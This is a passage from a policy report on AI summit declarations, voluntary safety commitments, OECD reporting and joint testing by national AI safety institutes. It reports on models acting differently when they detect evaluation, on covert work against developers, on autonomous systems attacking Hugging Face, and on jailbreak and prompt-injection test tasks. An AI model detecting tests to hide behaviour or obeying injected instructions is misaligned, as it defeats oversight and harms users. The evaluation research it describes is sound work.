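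India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the New Delhi Declaration, which opens with a Sanskrit motto meaning "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". It has seven pillars, or "chakras", each with at least one initiative attached:

| Pillar | Initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, for repeating and scaling up successful uses of AI |
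| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about the adoption of AI |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

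All the initiatives are voluntary, so a government could endorse the whole declaration and join none of them without breaking its word. The endorsers only "take note of" most of them, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without promising support. There are no budgets, deadlines or targets, and nobody is responsible for checking whether anything happens.

The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "transparency". In the nearest passage, on secure and trusted AI, the endorsers call it important to better understand "potential security aspects", and they recognise the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". The Trusted AI Commons could still help a small country that wants to test models but cannot afford to design its own tests, if others contribute good ones.

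The separate, voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments were more specific. Under one of the two, companies and governments are to develop data and tests for under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The stated purpose is to make AI work better for more people, but such tests could also improve safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language the developer has hardly tested.

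The leaders in New Delhi had little influence on the declaration's wording. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to EU member states on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text, which is dated nine days later. Officials had already revised the draft at least once, so they may have removed stronger language earlier.

News reports disagree about how many governments endorsed the declaration, mainly because they counted on different days. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, cited 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Some headlines misreported this as "88 countries". Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi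 Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The current list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. One more country must have joined after the count of 91 was published.

### Who endorsed which text

The official lists show the following pattern for the four governments that matter most to this history:

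| Text | United States | China | EU | United Kingdom | All endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 28 countries and the EU, plus New Zealand later |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
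| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

The American return in New Delhi is fairly easy to explain, because the Trump administration could sign the text without accepting anything that Vance had attacked. The text refers to respecting national sovereignty and to policies that "enable innovation". It omits the UN dialogue, the UN panel and market concentration, all of which were in the Paris Statement.

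Britain's return is harder to explain, because the New Delhi Declaration contains even less on national security and global governance than the Paris Statement. The reasons Britain gave for refusing to sign in 2025 therefore applied more strongly in 2026. Perhaps ministers decided that signing had no downside, or did not want to offend India. The American position may also have influenced Britain in Paris more than its spokesperson's explanation suggested. The texts alone cannot show why Britain changed course, but they make its stated explanation look incomplete.

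### Did wider agreement weaken the content?

The first summit had "Safety" in its title, the third had "Action" and the fourth had "Impact". In their language on severe risks, governments referred to catastrophic harm at Bletchley, weapons and loss of control at Seoul, and information integrity in Paris, but they included no such language in New Delhi. Over the same period, the number of endorsers more than tripled. One interpretation is that the hosts gained signatures by deleting whatever anyone might object to. The New Delhi list supports this view because it includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel, and governments so hostile to one another are unlikely to agree on anything demanding.

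The earlier summits are harder to fit into this account. The United States and China both accepted the strong warning at Bletchley. Ministers from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were among those who signed the specific language at Seoul, so governments in the global South were willing to discuss severe risks. The Paris hosts offered a much weaker text on risk and still lost two of the most important signatures.

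The hosts' aims and the change of government in Washington probably explain more than the number of governments attending. France and India both wanted summits about access, growth and the public interest, and after January 2025 the United States was unlikely to sign a strong text on safety. The organisers in New Delhi may therefore have given up more to win over Washington than to win over dozens of new governments. With only four summits, each with a different host and political climate, nobody can separate these causes with confidence.

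A more charitable explanation is that the work on severe risks had moved elsewhere. By 2026 government institutes were testing models and Bengio's group was writing scientific reports, so diplomats may have felt less need to cover these risks in a declaration. That division of labour is reasonable for the science, but technical experts can only estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist, and governments have to decide how much of that risk to accept. The search for thresholds was the summits' one real attempt to make governments decide.

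Wider membership did bring some gains. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, seven the Paris Statement and 12 the New Delhi Declaration. The agenda also moved towards the newcomers' needs, such as affordable computing power, skills and AI that works in local languages. Governments of countries where most people lack reliable internet have good reason to put these first. Future rules for frontier AI will be easier to apply widely if the countries that only use the technology have had a say in them.

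These gains were limited. Nigeria, which endorsed texts at the first three summits, and South Africa, which signed in Paris, are not on the New Delhi list. The countries that joined received recognition and voluntary platforms, but no promise of money or computing power. Fortune reported that some people who had hoped for a real shift in global governance left with mixed feelings. The Seoul ministers had covered both severe risks and the needs of developing countries in one statement, which suggests that including the global South did not require dropping severe risks.

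### Proposals for the future of the series

Shortly before the Paris summit, 30 researchers suggested in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) how the summits could combine a wide membership with concrete results. They drew on a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits, and argued that the series should keep its focus on the most capable AI systems because no other international forum was dedicated to them. The group included scholars in Beijing and Shanghai and staff of Google DeepMind, and not all of its members agreed with every recommendation.

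Their main proposal is to split the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its core group would be perhaps 15 countries and the EU, selected by criteria such as their AI capabilities or their legal authority over leading developers. The group would include China, India and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States and its allies, and leading AI companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover AI's benefits and its wider effects on society. Governments would concentrate any political declaration on Track 1, so that a text about severe risks would not need approval from all the participants who came to discuss topics such as jobs or farming.

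The researchers also proposed some permanent machinery:

- a small core staff that would carry on from one summit to the next, which could keep track of earlier promises
- a "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts to plan the agenda over several years
- bids to host, two years in advance, with the role rotating between regions
- technical and ministerial meetings between the annual summits to check progress

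A troika with a small staff would at least have made it harder to drop the Seoul thresholds between summits, since somebody would have had to report on them in Paris. The two-track split is more open to dispute. Countries outside the core group would have little say over risks that could affect them just as badly, and Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that any test for membership could look biased. Track 1 would also include both the United States and China, so it would not remove the disagreements that kept each from signing one summit's declaration. The researchers judged that sustained political will would matter more than any design.

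### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will shape the summit's strategy as the Swiss government's delegate. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

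The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, and Swissinfo reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said Switzerland looks forward to working with it. In October 2026 Parmelin also called India a key partner for Geneva, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). The three successive hosts are in contact, almost as an informal troika, but the series still has no common staff or fixed membership.

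The two Swiss priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is leading the preparations, also wants to emphasise the participation of developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Safety is back among the official aims, but the Swiss wording refers to the use of AI, whereas the aim at Bletchley was the safe development of frontier models. The Swiss announcements contain no plan to revive the thresholds. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can still raise the subject at the open consultations Switzerland is organising before June.

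## Companies' voluntary promises to disclose: the Seoul commitments and the G7 reporting framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers agreed to seek shared thresholds for severe risks, but they had presented none by the Paris summit nine months later. Companies in Seoul made a voluntary promise to set and publish their own thresholds. The G7 has meanwhile asked organisations to report voluntarily on how they manage AI risks. In 2026 some American developers went further with a voluntary promise to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

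### What the Seoul signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, with 16 signatories. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai signed although China's government signed none of the Seoul texts. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated on 7 February 2025, lists 20 signatories, including two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai.

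The text contains eight commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* describes them as serving three outcomes, which broadly concern managing risk, accountable governance and transparency. In practice a signatory promises to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, which means before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
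2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, with input from trusted bodies such as its home government
3. decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
4. refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold
5. publish a safety framework that explains all this, before the Paris summit of February 2025

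As a hypothetical example, a developer might decide that a model crosses a threshold once it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Its framework would describe how it tests for this ability and what precautions it would then take, such as keeping the model's weights on isolated computers and selling access only to vetted customers. If a new model shows this ability in the tests before the precautions are ready, the developer has promised to hold it back.

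Holden Karnofsky, an American writer on AI risk, called rules of this kind "if-then commitments". He argued that people who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) traces the idea to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework. Anthropic had worked on it with METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

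One weakness of the commitments is that each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges its own safeguards. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always conclude that its safeguards are good enough. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, pointed out that pausing development is so expensive that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. The companies' frameworks also use different terms and levels of detail, so readers cannot easily tell whether one company accepts more risk than another.

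Even so, publishing a threshold has some value, because employees, journalists and regulators can notice when a company doesn't do what it said it would. Some companies also promise confidential reporting in their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, has promised to share information with the appropriate government authorities when one of its models reaches a critical level of capability.

### Who published a framework

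Outsiders can check the promise to publish a safety framework more easily than the other promises. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had failed to honour it. As of December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 companies had published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

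A rate of 12 out of 20 is respectable for a promise without penalties, but the Seoul summit could have prompted at most ten of those frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted theirs in 2023. Some of the other ten companies might have copied their rivals even without the summit. The commitments probably sped up the spread of frameworks by giving companies a deadline and a list of what to include.

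Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so the number of published frameworks is now a less reliable measure of the Seoul promise's effect. The voluntary promise now matters most for developers not covered by such a law.

Despite the missing frameworks, Chinese companies have made other safety commitments. Seventeen, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed a separate set in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, promising to assess safety before release and to keep testing afterwards. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version that also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". That same month, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework that other companies could adopt almost unchanged. It sets "yellow lines" that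 give early warning and "red lines" that a developer must not cross.

However, Chinese developers disclose little about what they find. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. Only three of the 13 Chinese developers surveyed by Concordia AI had published any results from risk evaluations. Foreign governments therefore have little public evidence about the dangers of China's leading models, even when developers have tested for them.

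### Weaker promises and two decisions

A company can also publish a framework and later weaken it. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society is not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which a company without clear yes-or-no thresholds accepts a little more risk each time.

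Anthropic still had a framework after the revision, so any count of published frameworks would list it as compliant. But the pledge it removed closely resembled the strictest of the Seoul commitments. The change also undermines the reasoning behind that commitment, which relied on each signatory being willing to stop on its own. Anthropic had pioneered such promises, and it concluded that it couldn't keep this one unless other companies did the same.

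Two decisions come closer to changed conduct, the highest of the five levels of result. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened the security of Claude Opus 4's weights and made the model's safeguards harder to get around, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the company's safety framework. This is how a safety framework should work, but Anthropic had written its framework before the Seoul commitments.

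On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". The Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model in an extreme case, but Altman did not connect the decision to Seoul in his reported remarks. OpenAI was also under pressure from an embarrassing hacking incident and from public alarm, and its president was about to sign a new safety accord at the White House.

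### The G7's code and the OECD's reports

The G7 instead asked organisations to answer a common set of questions. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code initially included no way to tell who was following it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 governments asked the OECD to find one, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

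The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. The original questionnaire covered seven areas, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*:

- identifying risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- authenticating content, for example by marking images that AI has made
- research on AI safety
- advancing human and global interests

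Organisations fill in the form themselves, and the OECD publishes their answers in full and encourages annual updates. Since everyone answers the same questions, a reader can in principle compare two companies' answers, which is much harder with safety frameworks that each company has organised in its own way.

The OECD published the first 19 organisations' reports in April 2025, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By 30 November 2026 it had listed 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Many organisations had reported twice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. No organisation from China has reported, which is unsurprising because the G7 began the process without China.

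Part of the growth came from a redesign. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, shortly before the June G7 summit in Evian, France. According to OECD (2026), the new form is simpler for small and medium-sized companies. It separates organisations that develop models from those that build applications on them or only use them, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

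The redesign brought in many newcomers, but few of them build frontier models. The number of French organisations on the list rose from none in 2025 to ten in 2026, when France held the presidency. One of them was RATP, which runs the Paris metro. A South Korean preparatory school has reported in both years. Reports from such organisations may help others adopting AI, but they add nothing to public knowledge of what the most capable models can do.

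More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to complete the new form, and the OECD asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis. By the end of November, fewer than half had a 2026 report on the list. Mistral AI, one of Europe's leading developers, and Japan's SoftBank had pledged but were not yet listed. Meta and xAI, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, did not pledge.

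The quality of the answers is harder to judge than their number. The OECD does not review or verify submissions, and it warns that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. Suppose two developers answer the same question about how they test for dangerous abilities before release. One writes that expert teams carry out rigorous testing in line with best practice. The other writes that 12 outside biologists tried to get help with 40 laboratory tasks, succeeded with three, and persuaded the company to add a filter. Both would appear on the same list with the same standing, although only the second has given readers details they could check, and even that answer would depend on the company's honesty.

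The OECD's own analysis of the first round has the same limitation. It found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). This may well be true, but the evidence was what the developers chose to report about themselves.

Participants reported several internal benefits from the process, according to *Reporting Framework*, a page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A company that has to say who is responsible for incident reports may find that it has not assigned anyone. Appointing someone would change how the company operates, though outsiders would seldom hear about it.

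### Whether disclosure rose

Companies publish more documents about safety than they did in 2023. Only a handful of safety frameworks existed before Seoul, and no Hiroshima reports before 2025. But a framework is a plan, like those governments requested at Bletchley, and a Hiroshima report describes general practices. Neither has to include a model's test results.

The most careful check on companies' promises covers an earlier set that the Biden White House obtained. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments, including on testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, the security of model weights, and public reporting of models' abilities and limits. The Seoul commitments built partly on these promises, so the companies' record on the earlier set is relevant to both.

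Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies using a method adapted from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which also used yes-or-no indicators. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. The indicators included whether a company reports its safety evaluations and whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, with some help from an AI search tool. A company scored one point for each indicator where they found enough evidence and zero where they did not.

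The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about safety. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

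The scores are better evidence about disclosure than about safety. A zero does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and just one of the eight commitments was a promise to inform the public. A company that protects its model weights well may withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories, such as Apple and Salesforce, also have very different businesses from OpenAI's, so a commitment written for frontier developers may not suit them.

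A high score is also open to doubt, because almost any large company can point to something that fits a promise as broad as "empowering trust and safety teams". The study has no scores from before the promises, so it can't show that disclosure rose, let alone that the promises caused a rise. The researchers were aware of this problem and recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, stating whether they had changed anything or had already been doing what they promised.

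They also recommended more precise commitments that state what evidence would count as success, and separate commitments for different kinds of company. The Seoul commitments were an improvement in one respect, because anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by February 2025, but they included no comparable test of whether the company had followed it.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

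If companies publish mostly plans and general descriptions, outsiders need another way to find out what happens in practice, such as testing the models. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

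Several companies promised much more in September 2026, after news spread that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI on 12 September. Evaluators with this access could watch a model develop during training and ask engineers what worried them, whereas earlier evaluators had mostly tested nearly finished models.

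The promises soon became semi-official. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI joined President Trump in signing "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a board committee examine the auditor's reports. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put so much faith in it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

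Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It argued that evaluators could see safety information too sensitive to publish and share their conclusions about it. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

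OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, with four organisations. Their announcements and a review of the programme by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give the main terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
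| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

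These are serious organisations with useful questions, but the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so an engineer with a safety complaint might well decide to keep quiet.

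OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI deserved credit for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act. He also thought it had plausibly met its obligations under the White House accord but had retreated from Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

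The lack of settled standards is real, but OpenAI had a detailed proposal to work from. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to:

- choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them and that keep full editorial control
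- use several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public
- allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms, with only limited and temporary redactions
- protect them from lawsuits and loss of funding when their findings are unflattering
- give them the access of the company's own highly privileged employees

By this standard, OpenAI does well on variety, with four assessors, and on openness about terms. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and it takes no payment from the company, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI does worse on access and redactions. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These may be the company's strongest systems, and the public has no other way to learn about them. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's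 board, but Transluce's published terms do not provide for giving any government a copy.

Anthropic's difficulty is the independence of its evaluator. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consultancy would evaluate its models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest because the companies they inspect pay them, but they work under laws and professional standards that AI evaluators mostly lack.

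### Access and evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the American research institute Brookings, raises a more basic objection that better terms would not resolve. Access gives evaluators only an opportunity to find something. To produce evidence, they have to run a test that would probably have revealed a danger if one existed. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported widespread questions about whether the science is ready for such tests and about evaluators' independence.

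Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, which makes the problem worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to its earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. If evaluators look for sabotage and find none, the model may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. More access helps only if evaluators know how to tell which is true, for instance by comparing test results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Other scientists cannot repeat a test that depends on one company's secret data.

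The objection is sound, but it is a reason for better science as well as better access, since many important questions cannot be answered from outside. For example, a recent METR report covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR reported that it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own. Outsiders could not have measured that by testing a product on sale. The report is stronger evidence of new disclosure than a general description of a company's practices. Some campaigners responded to it by calling for regulation.

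Little of this progress came from the multilateral promises. Altman's pledge followed a security incident and a competitor's announcement, and the accord came from a meeting between one government and American companies. Seoul and the G7 had helped make it normal for companies to publish safety policies, but neither process had led them to offer this kind of access in the two years before the attack on Hugging Face. The first results will appear in 2027. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI begin in early December, and it has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

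## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

Evaluators inside a company work on terms that the company has accepted and can limit. Governments also have their own testers. An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its staff may measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack, try to get around the model's safeguards, or write software that other testers can use. Most institutes only advise and cannot order a company to change or withhold a model.

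### The Network and its members

National AI safety institutes formed a network partly to make their test results comparable, since a developer selling a model in several countries could otherwise face conflicting results. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit to launch the network, and it first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American institute, which is part of NIST, with founding the network.

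China is not a member of the Network. Its nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing organisations rather than a single government laboratory. Chinese universities and research institutes launched it around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. The association has not joined any of the Network's tests, though the two sides may have had contact at conferences. Staff from member countries such as Australia and Canada carried out the Network's tests of models in Mandarin and Cantonese.

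### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same public tests to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the aim was to learn how to test together, not to learn about Llama. Two of the tests, one of school mathematics and one of reading comprehension, were so easy for good models that the scores no longer distinguished between such models. The reading test included unanswerable questions, to see whether the model would make up an answer.

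| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

For the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes then shared their code and read the model's output together. They traced the differences to the limit on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model could write and the way a program picked the final answer out of that text.

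For example, a model might be asked how many pencils Sara has left after she buys three packs of 12 and gives seven away. It should calculate 36 and then 29. If it reaches the token limit after writing "36", the scoring program records 36 as its answer. If it writes "29 pencils, down from 36", a program that takes the last number also records 36. In both cases the tester marks the model wrong on a problem it can solve. Singapore's correction added 6.3 points, or about one problem in 16, without any change to the model.

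The reading scores differed because the British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans had it reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gave. Suppose the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "It was Marie Curie". Two of its four words match, so precision is 0.5, and it includes both correct words, so recall is 1. The F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. If the model followed an instruction to give only the name, its score would be 1.

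Neither team had made a mistake. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what the model can do when someone puts effort into getting the best results. For dangerous abilities, the second kind of score usually matters more, since a determined attacker would also put in that effort. The 9.4-point gap also affects the thresholds that ministers wanted after Seoul. If governments agreed that a model needs extra safeguards once it scores 80 on some test of dangerous ability, the same model could be above the threshold in Washington and below it in London. They would also need to agree on how to run the test.

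The American institute also tested Llama in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written its examples of reasoning only in English, so its method may have caused part of the gap.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next test, which examined whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members released a summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), on the day the Paris summit opened. The full report is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

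They started with about 700 prompts and produced more than 6,000 translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards. Another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable. Human annotators then made their own judgements, which took precedence.

The annotators accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English. Results were weakest on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored up to 14 points below the best of the other languages. A company could therefore miss problems if it tests only in English or assumes its English safeguards are the strongest.

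The AI judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, it had accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model recommended legal advice but also explained what the test required. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator did not.

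Scores in different languages were hard to compare. Each institute annotated between one and three languages, often with few people to check the work, so one country's staff may have been stricter than another's. However, Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses. Translation could also change what a prompt tested. Canada's institute pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016, so a prompt about misusing one of his poems no longer described an offence. The same response might be acceptable in Canada but unacceptable in a country with longer copyright.

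In a smaller part of the exercise, Britain ran Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, including a private French one, and colleagues translated tasks into Japanese and Korean. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts before they began, which shortened the review.

### Agents

AI agents use software tools to take actions such as sending an email, so they can cause harm directly. The institutes turned to agents in their third joint test, which UK AISI described in *International joint testing exercise* as the Network's largest so far. The institutes released their summary in July 2025, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

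Singapore led the main part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models that the report does not name: Model A, which is larger and has closed weights, and Model B, which is smaller and open. Each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay dropped out. There were three kinds of task:

- a harmful request, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent should refuse
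- a harmless request that leads the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction, such as sending the user's money to a stranger, which the agent should ignore
- a harmless request with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password, where the agent should leave the password out or check with the user

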